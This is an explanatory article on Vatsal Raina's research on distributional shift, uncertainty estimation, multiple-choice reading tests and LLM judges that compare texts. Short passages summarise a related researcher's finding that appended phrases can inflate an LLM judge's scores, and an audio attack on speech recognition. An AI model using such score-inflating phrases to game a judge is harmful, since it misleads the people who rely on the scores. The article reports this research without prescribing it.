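# Vatsal Raina's research on distributional shift, reading tests and LLM judges

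## Who is Vatsal Raina, and which research is his?

Vatsal Raina is a machine-learning researcher from the University of Cambridge who studies how far people can rely on a model's predictions and scores. His page on the website of Cambridge's Machine Intelligence Laboratory lists him as a graduate student of Mark Gales, a professor in the university's Department of Engineering. He co-wrote *Shifts* (2021) with Andrey Malinin, Yarin Gal and colleagues, and *Shifts 2.0* (2022) with Malinin, Andreas Athanasopoulos and colleagues. Both papers present datasets for testing models under conditions unlike those of their training. He has also written on multiple-choice reading tests and on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) that grade or rank texts.

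The *Vatsal Raina* page on dblp, an open computer science bibliography, lists 24 distinct works from 2020 to November 2025, if a preprint and its published version count as one. The earliest, with Gales and Kate Knill, is about detecting off-topic answers in spoken tests. Reading tests became his main subject in 2022, beginning with a paper on questions that have no correct option. That year he also began publishing with a largely Swiss group on software that marks multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Papers on language models that compare texts followed in 2024. A short biography on the *Vatsal Raina* page of Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, fits this list. It gives question answering and question generation as his main work and predictive uncertainty as a further interest.

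Gales co-authored 21 of the 24 works. Vatsal Raina is first author of ten, five of which concern multiple-choice tests. Malinin is first author of both Shifts papers. dblp lists the other names on those papers almost alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate how much of the work Vatsal Raina did.

### Two researchers named V. Raina

Vyas Raina is a different researcher in the same laboratory. His Machine Intelligence Laboratory page lists the same supervisor and office. Reference lists usually shorten first names to initials, and "V. Raina, A. Liusie and M. Gales, 2024" fits two papers on related subjects. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, by Vyas Raina, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, found that adding short phrases can inflate the scores a language model gives. *Finetuning LLMs for Comparative Assessment Tasks*, a preprint from September 2024, is by Vatsal Raina, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales.

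People often credit Vatsal Raina with a second paper that is not his, *Muting Whisper* (2024), in which Vyas Raina, Rao Ma and colleagues present an audio attack on large speech-recognition models. The publisher's records for both of these 2024 papers give the author's full first name as Vyas.

| Paper | Authors | Year |
|---|---|---|
| *Shifts* | Andrey Malinin and 15 others, among them both Vatsal Raina and Vyas Raina | 2021 |
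| *Shifts 2.0* | Andrey Malinin and 17 others, among them Vatsal Raina only | 2022 |
| *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* | Vyas Raina, Adian Liusie, Mark Gales | 2024 |
| *Muting Whisper* | Vyas Raina, Rao Ma, Charles McGhee, Kate Knill, Mark Gales | 2024 |
| *Finetuning LLMs for Comparative Assessment Tasks* | Vatsal Raina, Adian Liusie, Mark Gales | 2024 |

Work on detecting attacks on text is also Vyas Raina's. His personal page lists a 2022 conference paper on detecting text that someone has altered to mislead a model, and a 2020 talk on attacks against spoken-language tests. Dblp's list for Vatsal Raina has no title containing "attack" or "adversarial", and no paper on attackable samples, which are inputs where a small deliberate change is enough to flip the model's output. Absence from dblp is weaker evidence than a title page, since the list lacks at least one talk that Underline credits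 to him, on text embeddings, but nothing in the list supports crediting him with the attack papers.

Besides Shifts, dblp lists four works the two wrote together: a 2022 study of misleading correlations in text classification, a 2023 entry for a contest in summarising medical text, and two 2025 papers, one on a visual test for AI models and one on image retrieval.

### Affiliations and funding

*Shifts* lists Vatsal Raina at Cambridge's ALTA Institute (Automated Language Teaching and Assessment). *Shifts 2.0* lists him at both Cambridge and the University of Applied Sciences of Western Switzerland. He shares the Swiss affiliation with Mara Graziani and Nataliia Molchanova, his co-authors on the brain-scan papers.

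ALTA's researchers develop software that assesses learners' English, gives feedback and helps to produce and calibrate teaching material. One product is Speak & Improve, a tool for practising spoken English. ALTA describes itself as a joint undertaking of testing experts at Cambridge University Press & Assessment and AI specialists in the university's computer science and engineering departments. According to Cambridge Language Sciences' *New institute for Automated Language Teaching and Assessment ALTA*, the exam provider Cambridge English Language Assessment agreed to fund the first five years from October 2013. According to an early University of Cambridge article, over five million people a year took Cambridge Assessment's English tests. An exam board has good reason to ask whether a reading question really tests reading and whether it can trust an automatic mark, and much of Vatsal Raina's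 work addresses one of these two questions.

Vatsal Raina's doctoral funding came mainly from public money. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Vatsal Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) acknowledges a studentship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British state funder, with support from Cambridge Assessment, the university and ALTA. For Shifts, Cambridge University Press and Cambridge Assessment paid for the work of the Engineering Department's Speech Group, to which Gales and both Rainas belonged. The Russian technology company Yandex supplied the data and the resources to build the dataset, and Intel and the Turing Institute funded a separate group of co-authors.

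The link with the exam board also led to a public dataset of reading questions. The recommended citation in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *CUP&A Public Research Dataset Releases* lists one contributor only as "Raina, V.", but the entry in Cambridge's repository gives the first name as Vatsal.

His career since his doctoral years is less clear. The last dated page to describe his position, a July 2025 copy of the laboratory's page, still lists him as a graduate student. The University of Cambridge's *ALTA Spoken Language Processing Technology (SLPT) Project* also lists him among its current research students, on a page with news from 2025. Searches found neither a thesis nor a later position. He was still publishing that autumn. The dblp database lists preprints from September and October 2025, one on writing style in models that handle images and text and one on image retrieval,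 neither written with Gales.

Searches under Vatsal Raina's name have found no public statement on AI safety outside his papers. According to both Shifts papers, a model should keep performing well when conditions change, and should report high uncertainty when it doesn't, so that a person can step in. The first also includes the hope that the dataset will speed up work on "safe ML in general". The papers have 16 and 18 authors, so these are joint positions, and the text doesn't show who wrote which sentence. Vyas Raina's page states a personal aim of furthering safe AI in high-stakes settings, but quoting it as Vatsal Raina's would attribute to him a view he has not published.

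### Shift and robustness

Distributional shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a translation service trained on news reports and parliamentary speeches might be given a teenager's message full of slang, emojis and missing commas. Test data that resemble the training data are called matched data, and test data that differ from them in a known way are called shifted data. The distinction matters because models are usually tested on data held back from the training set. Malinin and colleagues point out in *Shifts* that a good result on such a test predicts good performance in use only if the test data and the data in use come from the same source, which they seldom do in practice.

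Robustness, unlike accuracy, is how little a model's performance falls when the data shift or somebody tampers with them. Suppose one speech recogniser gets 97% of words right in a quiet room and 70% in a busy café, while another gets 94% and 91%. The first is more accurate in the quiet room, but the second is far more robust to noise. The better choice depends on where the recogniser will be used, and a buyer who tested them only in the quiet room would choose the wrong one for a café.

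### Uncertainty and ensembles

No model is robust to everything, so it helps to know when a prediction may be wrong. An uncertainty estimate is a number a model gives with each prediction to show how likely or how large an error is. Uncertainty has two sources, and *Shifts* illustrates both with examples from driving.

Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, when the car ahead of a self-driving car reaches a T-junction without indicating, nothing in the scene shows whether it will turn left or right. More footage of similar junctions would give better odds for each turn, but it would not reveal what this driver is about to do. Knowledge uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. A self-driving car faces it in a city where its makers never collected data, even though the street layout may be clear to locals, and recordings from that city would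 reduce it. Someone who sees only a high uncertainty number cannot tell which kind it is, and so cannot tell whether to collect more data or simply to slow down.

One common way to tell the two apart is to use an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task. Researchers average the models' predictions and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. It is like asking five friends how long the drive to the airport takes. If all five say about forty minutes, the average is probably safe. If their answers run from twenty minutes to an hour and a half, it is wise to leave early. Averaging can also improve the prediction. Each model tends to pick up some accidental patterns from its training, and *Shifts* explains that these differ from model to model and partly cancel out.

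When several models predict a quantity such as temperature, each gives a value and a variance, which is the expected scatter around that value. The total variance is the variance of the predicted values across the models, which measures knowledge uncertainty, plus the average of the predicted variances, which measures data uncertainty. Suppose three models forecast 10, 12 and 14 degrees for tomorrow, each with a predicted variance of 1. The forecasts lie 2, 0 and 2 degrees from their mean of 12, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7, and the total is about 3.7. If all three models had forecast 12 degrees, the total would be 1.

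An ensemble of ten models needs roughly ten times the computation of a single model. Its uncertainty estimate can also be low when it should be high, because models trained on the same data may agree on the same wrong answer.

### Judges, attacks and the difference from shift

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade or rank texts. For example, a teacher could paste each pupil's essay into a chatbot and ask for a mark out of ten. Distributional shift can cause problems for an LLM judge, as it can for any model. If the judge was trained mostly on text by fluent writers, essays by beginners in English are shifted data for it.

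*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* is about adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an input meant to make a model err. The attacks it covers are like a pupil adding an odd phrase to the end of every essay after discovering that it raises the mark, even though it makes the essays no better.

The judge may give both the beginner's essay and the doctored essay a wrong mark, but they call for different tests. Researchers can measure the effect of a shift by gathering beginners' essays and averaging the error, because those essays vary for reasons unrelated to the judge's weak points. A pupil who doctors an essay is looking for those weak points, and can try a hundred phrases and keep the one that works. The average error on ordinary essays doesn't show whether such a phrase exists.

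Uncertainty estimates are also harder to rely on against an opponent. Under shift, researchers hope that uncertainty rises with error, so that high uncertainty marks the worst predictions. But an attacker who can query the model can search for an input on which the model is wrong and its uncertainty estimate is low. *Shifts* mentions earlier work in which ensembles did detect adversarial attacks. However, its own test data contain only changes that arose without an opponent, such as driving scenes from new cities and informal text to translate, so a model that does well on them may still fail against someone trying to fool it.

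## What do multiple-choice reading tests measure, in models and in people?

In a multiple-choice reading test, a candidate reads a passage and a question about it, then picks one of several options, usually four. One option is correct, and the others are distractors. RACE, a large collection of English exam questions for Chinese school pupils, includes a passage about Jim's room with a question about where his bed is. The passage says it is near the door. The distractors are the window, the bookcase and the wall.

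A model takes such a test by scoring each option separately, processing it with the passage and the question as a single text. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Vatsal Raina and his co-authors mostly used ELECTRA, a language model from 2020 with 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Searches found no 2025 or 2026 study that repeats their tests on current models, so ELECTRA's scores describe an older model, not current ones. Flaws found in the exam questions still matter, because they don't depend on which model was used to find them.

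### When to leave a question blank

In *Answer Uncertainty and Unanswerability in Multiple-Choice Machine Reading Comprehension*, Vatsal Raina and Mark Gales (2022) examined whether a model's uncertainty could show when it should abstain, either because the exam takes marks off for wrong answers or because the question has no correct option. Their main uncertainty estimate was expected entropy, which measures how evenly each model in an ensemble spreads its probability over the options, averaged across the ensemble.

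Suppose a correct answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 5. Answering gains marks on average only if the chance of being right is above 5/8, or 62.5%. On ReClor, a set of logic questions that graduate students answer correctly only 63% of the time, the ensemble scored highest when it skipped the most uncertain 40%. On RACE, where it made fewer mistakes, it scored highest when it skipped 10%. Skipping didn't help when a wrong answer lost only 1 mark, because the break-even chance is then 1/4 and the most likely of four options always has at least that probability.

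Vatsal Raina and Gales also plotted error-retention curves, which show the average error as correct answers progressively replace the most uncertain predictions. The area under the curve, R-AUC, is lower when the wrong predictions tend to be the most uncertain ones. On ReClor, it was 0.147 for a random order, 0.045 for a perfect order and 0.096, halfway between them, when predictions were ranked by expected entropy. On RACE, the result for expected entropy was about 70% of the way from random to perfect.

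Questions with no correct option are harder to handle. Earlier work on unanswerable questions mostly used tests where the model picks a phrase from the passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to one such test, SQuAD. A system that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one.

Vatsal Raina and Gales created unanswerable multiple-choice questions from ordinary ones. They made four copies of each question and replaced a different option in each with "none of the above". One of the four copies lost its correct answer, so a quarter of the new questions were unanswerable.

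They then compared two detectors. They trained one on the full mixture, including questions where "none of the above" was right, and the other only on the answerable copies. The second detector flagged a question when its uncertainty passed a threshold. In the table, precision is the share of flagged questions that were unanswerable, recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two. Flagging every question would give an F1 of 40%.

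| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answerable questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | Uncertainty | 40.5% | 63.4% | 49.5% | about 31% |
| ReClor | Trained on unanswerable questions | 50.4% | 63.0% | 56.0% | about 21% |
| RACE | Uncertainty | 46.1% | 73.6% | 56.7% | about 29% |
| RACE | Trained on unanswerable questions | 70.1% | 70.6% | 70.3% | about 10% |

Vatsal Raina and Gales don't report the last column, but it follows from their precision and recall. ReClor's mixed test had 500 unanswerable and 1,500 answerable questions. The uncertainty detector correctly flagged 317 of the unanswerable ones. At 40.5% precision, it must have flagged about 783 questions, so it wrongly flagged about 466 answerable questions, nearly a third of the 1,500.

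Vatsal Raina and Gales write in their abstract that uncertainty outperforms the trained system on ReClor, which the table seems to contradict. Their claim is about overall accuracy, which counts both correct answers and correct flags. The uncertainty method reached 62.5% at its best threshold. The trained system reached 61.1% in its default setting, where it chose "none of the above" for 38% of questions, although that was the right answer for only 25%. At its own best threshold, the trained system reached 64.2%, and on RACE it scored higher than the uncertainty method even in its default setting, 77.7% to 72.6%. Uncertainty is better seen as a fallback for when there are no unanswerable examples to train on.

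On both tests, expected entropy, a measure of data uncertainty, detected unanswerable questions better than knowledge uncertainty, which is the disagreement between models in an ensemble. In theory, knowledge uncertainty should have done better, because unanswerable questions were shifted data for the detector. Perhaps removing the correct option leaves every model unsure in much the same way, so they hardly disagree.

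### Answering without the passage

Other questions are too easy because a candidate can answer them correctly without reading the passage. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Adian Liusie, Vatsal Raina and Gales (2022) measured how often a model could do this. Liusie and Raina contributed equally. The team removed the passages, trained ELECTRA on what was left, and tested it on new questions from the same source. Besides ReClor, they used RACE++, which adds college questions to RACE, and COSMOSQA, which tests common sense about everyday stories.

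| Test | Passage, question and options | Question and options | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 85.0% | 57.3% | 41.8% |
| COSMOSQA | 84.5% | 68.5% | 57.4% |
| ReClor | 69.8% | 51.8% | 49.0% |

Blind guessing would score 25%. If the RACE++ model either knew an answer or guessed blindly, a score of 57% would mean that it knew about 43% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly.

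The title points to world knowledge as the cause, but the last column suggests a second one, patterns in how the options were written. On RACE++, adding the question raises the score by more than 15 points over the options alone, and much of that gain seems to come from real knowledge, such as the fact that people use Google mainly to search for information. On ReClor, the question adds less than 3 points, so the model must have relied mostly on patterns in the options. Such patterns don't carry over well to other tests, and the passage-free ReClor model got only 31% on RACE++. The passage-free RACE++ model got 54% on COSMOSQA, while a version that saw only the options got 21%. This supports Liusie and colleagues' view that the RACE++ model had learned something more general than the quirks of one dataset.

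To find the individual questions at fault, they also used the effective number of options. This is 2 to the power of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy, in bits, of the passage-free model's probabilities. It is 1 when the model is certain of one option and 4 when the model gives four options equal probability. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first option contributes 0.36 bits and the other three together contribute 1.00. The entropy is therefore 1.36 bits and the effective number of options is about 2.6, so general knowledge has in effect ruled out between one and two of the four options.

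A low number shows that the model is confident, but a confident model can still be wrong. Liusie and colleagues therefore first adjusted the probabilities so that average confidence matched accuracy. They also asked three graduate students to answer without the passages. The students got 92% right on the 100 questions where the model was most certain and 32% on the 100 where it was least certain. This check was small, used highly educated readers and covered only the two extremes, but it shows that people can use the same shortcuts.

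The entropy also helps identify good questions. If it falls sharply once the model has the passage, the model is relying on the passage to answer. On the 50 questions with the largest fall, having the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points, compared with less than 25 on the 50 with the smallest fall.

When a reading test question has a shortcut, the mark reflects another ability as well as reading. A candidate who knows what Google does can get the mark without reading, while an equally good reader who has never used the internet has to find the answer in the passage. How much this matters depends on the question. Another RACE++ item asks for the meaning of "scorched". Candidates can choose "burned" without reading the passage, but they still need to know English.

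Better distractors can remove some of the shortcuts. In *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests* (2023), Vatsal Raina, Liusie and Gales asked ChatGPT to make the RACE++ distractors more plausible. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 39.3% without the passage and from 85.0% to 74.6% with it, so having the passage now raised accuracy by 35 points instead of 28. Both falls may partly have other causes. The researchers did no large-scale human check that the new distractors were still wrong, and ChatGPT's distractors were a distributional shift for a model trained on exam questions.

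### Checking questions that a model has written

Exam boards need many new questions, and a language model can write them quickly. In *Multiple-Choice Question Generation*, Vatsal Raina and Gales (2022) trained T5, a pretrained language model, to write a question and four options for a given passage, with the correct option first. Word overlap with a human-written example, which researchers often use to grade generated text, is a poor measure here because a good question may share no words with the one an examiner wrote.

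They began with two basic requirements. Only 77% of the questions had four different options, and in only 44% did all three models of a reading ensemble choose the first option. Of 1,542 generated questions, 354 met both requirements. The authors then measured four qualities:

- Grammar: an automatic error checker found essentially no mistakes.
- Answerability: they used the reading ensemble's expected entropy, where lower is better. It averaged 0.27 for human-written questions, 0.84 for all generated ones and 0.64 for the 354.
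- Diversity: they sorted questions into those that make sense alone and those that need the options, such as "What is the best title for this passage?", and measured how evenly the two types were mixed. Human-written questions scored 0.78 and generated ones 0.62.
- Complexity: a classifier rated questions from 0 (middle school) to 1 (college). Human-written questions averaged 0.44, all generated ones 0.40 and the 354 only 0.38.

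The answerability check has the most serious weakness. The ensemble may be uncertain because a question is faulty or because it is hard, and the check doesn't distinguish the two. A filter that relies on the same models is therefore likely to remove good hard questions, and the slightly lower complexity of the 354 is consistent with this. The check can also pass a bad question, such as the one about Google, which would score very well on answerability although it tests no reading.

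Distractors can also be correct answers. One generated question asked which statement about a student called Wheeler was true, and three of the four options were true. The diversity check is crude because it sorts questions by whether they contain the word "passage". Vatsal Raina and Gales acknowledge that they did no human evaluation, so it is unknown how well their scores match a teacher's judgement.

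Newer studies rely more on people to evaluate generated questions. *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026) describes ReQUESTA, a system that splits question writing among specialised components. Its developers used learners' answers and expert ratings to compare it with a single request to GPT-5. ReQUESTA's questions were harder and better at separating strong learners from weak ones. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (2026), human raters checked whether generated questions were valid and judged which of two questions was harder.

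### Do models make the same mistakes as candidates?

Exam boards usually try out new questions on real candidates, which is slow and expensive. A model could replace part of that trial if the probabilities it gave the answer options matched the candidates' choices. Liusie, Vatsal Raina and colleagues tested this in *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023), using 448 questions from English exams, each answered by at least 100 candidates. The exams ranged from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (near-native).

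At B1, ELECTRA put 88% of its probability on the correct option on average, but only 59% of candidates chose it. At C1 the averages were close, at 59% for the model and 61% for candidates, but the answers were distributed differently. The candidates' most popular option was correct on 90% of the C1 questions, while the model's most probable option was correct on only 57%. Candidates' wrong answers were spread across the distractors, whereas the model often put most of its probability on a single wrong option. Removing the passage lowered the model's C1 accuracy only to 51%, a difference of four questions out of 72.

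Liusie and colleagues then adjusted the model's probabilities by moving some to the correct option and flattening the result, so that the averages at each level matched those of the candidates. For a typical B1 question, this reduced the share of candidates that the model's prediction put on the wrong option from 37% to 22%. At C1, the share fell only from 37% to 30%. These results are probably a little flattering, because the researchers chose the settings using the same answers they were trying to predict.

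The match is even weaker for distractors alone. In *Assessing Distractors*, Vatsal Raina and colleagues ranked each question's distractors by the model's probabilities and by the candidates' choices. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.25. When they ranked whole questions by how attractive their distractors were, the correlation was 0.22.

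The authors suggest that noise in the candidates' answers may explain part of this. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) likewise treats such answers as a mix of knowledge, strategy and noise. The explanation is plausible within a question. If 60 of 100 candidates are right, the other 40 are spread over three distractors, about 13 each, and chance can easily change the distractors' ranking. The total number of wrong answers is steadier, so noise explains less of the 0.22. Mixing the levels probably matters more for that figure, because the model made more mistakes at the higher levels, while the candidates did not, since they were stronger at each successive level.

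Even a rough match can still help examiners find weak distractors and rewrite them before any candidate sees them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a common guideline that each distractor should attract around 5% of candidates, except on very easy questions. Liusie and colleagues counted a distractor as weak if fewer than 10% of candidates chose it, and found that selecting the options the model rated least probable identified weak distractors much better than chance.

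In *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension*, Vatsal Raina and Gales (2024) ranked 658 Cambridge questions by predicted difficulty and compared the results with difficulty scores adjusted for the strength of the candidates who took each exam. A reading model's probability of being wrong had a rank correlation of 0.31 with those scores. A classifier trained on RACE++ school levels reached 0.39. GPT-3.5 reached only 0.18 when asked to rate each question from 1 to 10, but 0.40 when asked which of two questions was harder. Combining those comparisons with the classifier gave 0.44.

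For comparison, the share of real candidates who answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.95 with its difficulty within the B1 exams, and 0.72 across all levels, where candidates of different ability took different questions. The best automatic ranking had a much lower correlation than either. It could help an exam board decide which questions to trial first, but the board would still need to trial them.

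## How far can the scores of an LLM judge be trusted?

In absolute scoring, an LLM judge scores one text at a time, for example from 1 to 10. In comparative assessment, it picks the better of two texts, and researchers build a ranking from many such choices. Adian Liusie, Potsawee Manakul and Mark Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, used a plain prompt, "Which Summary is more consistent, Summary A or Summary B?" With medium-sized models, such comparisons matched human ratings better than absolute scores did. The same was true when GPT-3.5 ranked exam questions by difficulty.

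Comparing texts in pairs takes many more requests to the judge than scoring them one at a time. Scoring 16 texts takes 16 requests, but comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Researchers show both orders to offset position bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour a text because of its place in the prompt. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of texts, so 1,056 short stories would need over 1.1 million comparisons in both orders.

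In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024), Liusie, Vatsal Raina, Yassir Fathullah and Gales looked for a way to get almost the same ranking from a small share of the comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

The simplest ranking counts how often each text wins. With few comparisons this is unfair, because a text compared with only three weak ones can win every time. Counting wins also ignores the probability that comes with each of the judge's answers, even though a win at 0.95 suggests a larger gap between two texts than a win at 0.55.

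Liusie and colleagues use both the probability and the strength of the opponent. They treat each comparison as an "expert" that gives a probability distribution over the difference between two texts' scores. Multiplying the distributions gives the probability of any full set of scores:

p(s₁, …, sₙ | all comparisons) = (1/Z) × ∏ p(sᵢ − sⱼ | pᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of text i, pᵢⱼ is the judge's probability that text i is better than text j, and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. In this model, called a product of experts, a set of scores is probable only if it fits the comparisons reasonably well, and the most probable set is the prediction.

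In the Gaussian version, every expert is a bell curve of the same width, centred on α(pᵢⱼ − β). The constant α only sets the scale of the scores, and β is the probability that counts as a tie, normally 0.5. The most probable scores are then those with the smallest sum of squared errors, and a single formula gives them:

ŝ = α (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ m

Each row of the matrix W represents one comparison, with 1 in the column of the first text, −1 in the column of the second and 0 elsewhere. The list m holds the values pᵢⱼ − β. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so an extra row in W and a matching 0 in m set one text's score to zero. Setting the mean score to zero instead would give the same differences.

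Suppose the experts for three texts centre on the score differences A − B = 1, B − C = 1 and A − C = 1.4. These can't all be right, since the first two imply that A − C is 2. If the mean score is zero and the judge has compared every pair, each text's score is the sum of its leads over the others divided by the number of texts. A leads by 1 and 1.4, so it scores 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. B trails A by 1 and leads C by 1, so it scores 0, and C scores −0.8. The differences are now 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, each 0.2 away from the centre of its expert.

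If the judge had never compared A with C, the scores would be 1, 0 and −1. The method can still place A above C because the judge has compared both with B, and this is why it needs fewer comparisons. But nothing would then reveal that the judge's answers conflict.

Liusie and colleagues also tried an expert based on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players from match results. The model turns a score difference into a chance of winning, and a judge's probability of 0.8 counts as 80% of a win and 20% of a loss. It has no closed-form solution, so a computer has to find the scores step by step, but its rankings were usually about as good as the Gaussian expert's.

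Both versions treat the comparisons as independent, although one judge makes them all. If that judge favours long texts, its comparisons will tend to err in the same direction, and the fitted scores will reflect that error.

### Position bias and the choice of pairs

Some judges have a strong position bias. Over many random pairs, an unbiased judge should give the first text an average probability of 0.5. Mistral-7B averaged 0.51, but Llama2-7B averaged 0.78.

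One remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and average the answers: ½(pᵢⱼ + 1 − pⱼᵢ). This doubles the number of requests. Another is to ask once and set β to the judge's average probability. For Llama2-7B, a probability of 0.78 then counts as a tie, and 0.70 counts slightly against the first text. In most of the tests by Liusie and colleagues, asking once with this correction worked about as well as asking twice when both methods used the same total number of requests. But the correction is the same for every pair, so it can't remove a bias that is stronger for some pairs than for others.

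The Gaussian version also gives a rule for choosing which pair to compare next. If V = (WᵀW)⁻¹, the rule picks the pair with the largest value of

Vᵢᵢ + Vⱼⱼ − 2Vᵢⱼ

This is proportional to the variance of the difference between the two scores, so the judge next compares the two texts whose gap is least certain. After comparisons of A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C has twice the variance of the other two gaps, so the judge compares A and C next. The choice depends only on which pairs the judge has compared, not on its answers, so researchers can plan all the comparisons in advance.

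Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, improved on this by choosing the pair most likely to be in the wrong order. They compared their rule with the earlier paper's rule for Bradley-Terry experts. When a small model judged the coherence of 16 summaries, their rule needed about 28 comparisons to reach 90% of the performance of the full set of comparisons, while the earlier rule needed about 83. On a set of 1,056 stories, where they chose pairs in large batches, the earlier rule did worse than picking pairs at random.

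### How closely the rankings matched human ratings

Liusie and colleagues used four datasets with human ratings or difficulty scores:

- SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each.
- HANNA has 1,056 machine-written stories, which the judges compared for coherence, complexity and surprise.
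- CMCQRD is the Cambridge set of 658 reading questions with difficulty scores.

The judges were open models from 2022 and 2023 with 3 to 13 billion parameters. None had any training for the task. On SummEval, the rank correlations with human ratings were:

| Judge | 48 comparisons, counting wins | 48 comparisons, product of experts | All 240 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.216 | 0.268 | 0.284 |
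| Llama2-13B | 0.308 | 0.377 | 0.393 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.297 | 0.332 | 0.377 |
| FlanT5-3B | 0.341 | 0.426 | 0.443 |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.312 | 0.385 | 0.405 |

With a fifth of the comparisons, the product of experts came within 0.02 of the full-set result for every judge except Mistral-7B. Choosing the pairs by the Gaussian rule instead of at random added 0.005 to 0.008.

The last column matters more for trust. With all 240 comparisons, counting wins gives nearly the same correlations as the product of experts. The product of experts therefore saves requests but can't make up for a weak judge. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.4 means the judge and the human raters put about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. That may be enough to compare two summarising systems over hundreds of articles, but it is a poor basis for a decision about a single text.

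When all comparisons were used on TopicalChat, correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. On the stories and reading questions they ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, and they hardly changed as the number of comparisons grew from 5 to 50 times the number of texts. According to the abstract, as few as 2% of comparisons can perform like the full set. For HANNA, 2% is about ten comparisons per story. The flat results make this claim plausible, but the researchers never ran the full set on these large datasets. They sampled 200,000 comparisons, less than a fifth of the total for HANNA.

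Comparison also did better than G-Eval, an absolute-scoring method, in 13 of 14 tests with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Absolute scores may still be worth collecting. When Fathullah and Gales added them to a FlanT5 judge's comparisons, the judge's average correlation on SummEval rose from 0.423 to 0.432.

Fathullah and Gales also tested whether an uncertainty estimate could show which rankings to trust. For each article, they used the spread of the predicted scores to guess whether the ranking of its 16 summaries was better or worse than the median. The best version reached 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is too weak to tell a user reliably which rankings need a human check. They attribute part of the problem to overconfident judges, but a standard correction for overconfidence didn't solve it.

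### Training a judge to compare

A judge can also learn from examples that people have already scored. Vatsal Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Finetuning LLMs for Comparative Assessment Tasks*, trained models to output a probability that reflects the size of the gap between two texts:

pᵢⱼ = sigmoid((sᵢ − sⱼ) / (γ × SD))

SD is the standard deviation of the training scores, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The constant γ controls how far apart the scores of two texts must be before the target comes close to 0 or 1. With the best value of γ, which was 5, two questions whose scores are one standard deviation apart have a target of 0.55, and two that are three standard deviations apart have a target of 0.65. Ordinary "hard" training would use a target of 1 in both cases and lose the information about the size of the gap.

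The tasks were to rank medical exam questions by how long candidates took to answer them, and the Cambridge reading questions by difficulty. The table gives rank correlations with the true values, first with all comparisons and then with four times as many comparisons as questions.

| Judge | Training | Response time, all | Response time, few | Difficulty, all | Difficulty, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
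| GPT-4o mini | None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.479 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4o mini | Hard | 0.733 | 0.648 | 0.538 | 0.509 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.263 | 0.229 | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard | 0.693 | 0.596 | 0.419 | 0.413 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Soft | 0.693 | 0.613 | 0.478 | 0.481 |

Most of the gain comes from training itself, not from using soft targets. Soft targets help somewhat for difficulty, where a few comparisons did as well as the full set. They barely help for response time, where using few comparisons still lowered the correlation by 0.08. GPT-4o mini has no soft-target result because OpenAI's training service accepted only hard labels.

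These judges need several hundred questions with known scores, so they are no use for a new task without such data. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results don't show how accurate a trained judge would be on another exam or with weaker candidates. Training doesn't always help much. When Raina and colleagues predicted the difficulty of the medical questions instead, their best system's typical error was only about 6% lower than the error from always guessing the average.

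### Agreement, consistency and resistance to manipulation

Trust in an LLM judge depends on at least three separate properties: agreement with human ratings, consistent verdicts when only the order or wording of the prompt changes, and resistance to manipulation. A judge can do well on one and badly on another. For example, Llama2-7B had much more position bias than Mistral-7B, but after the researchers corrected for it, Llama2-7B's story rankings agreed better with people's on two of the three qualities judged.

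How closely an LLM judge agrees with people depends heavily on the task. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell if two database entries refer to the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7's scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on about 100 pairs. The two human raters had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, so personal opinion made little difference on this task. Opinions about a story's coherence are likely to vary more.

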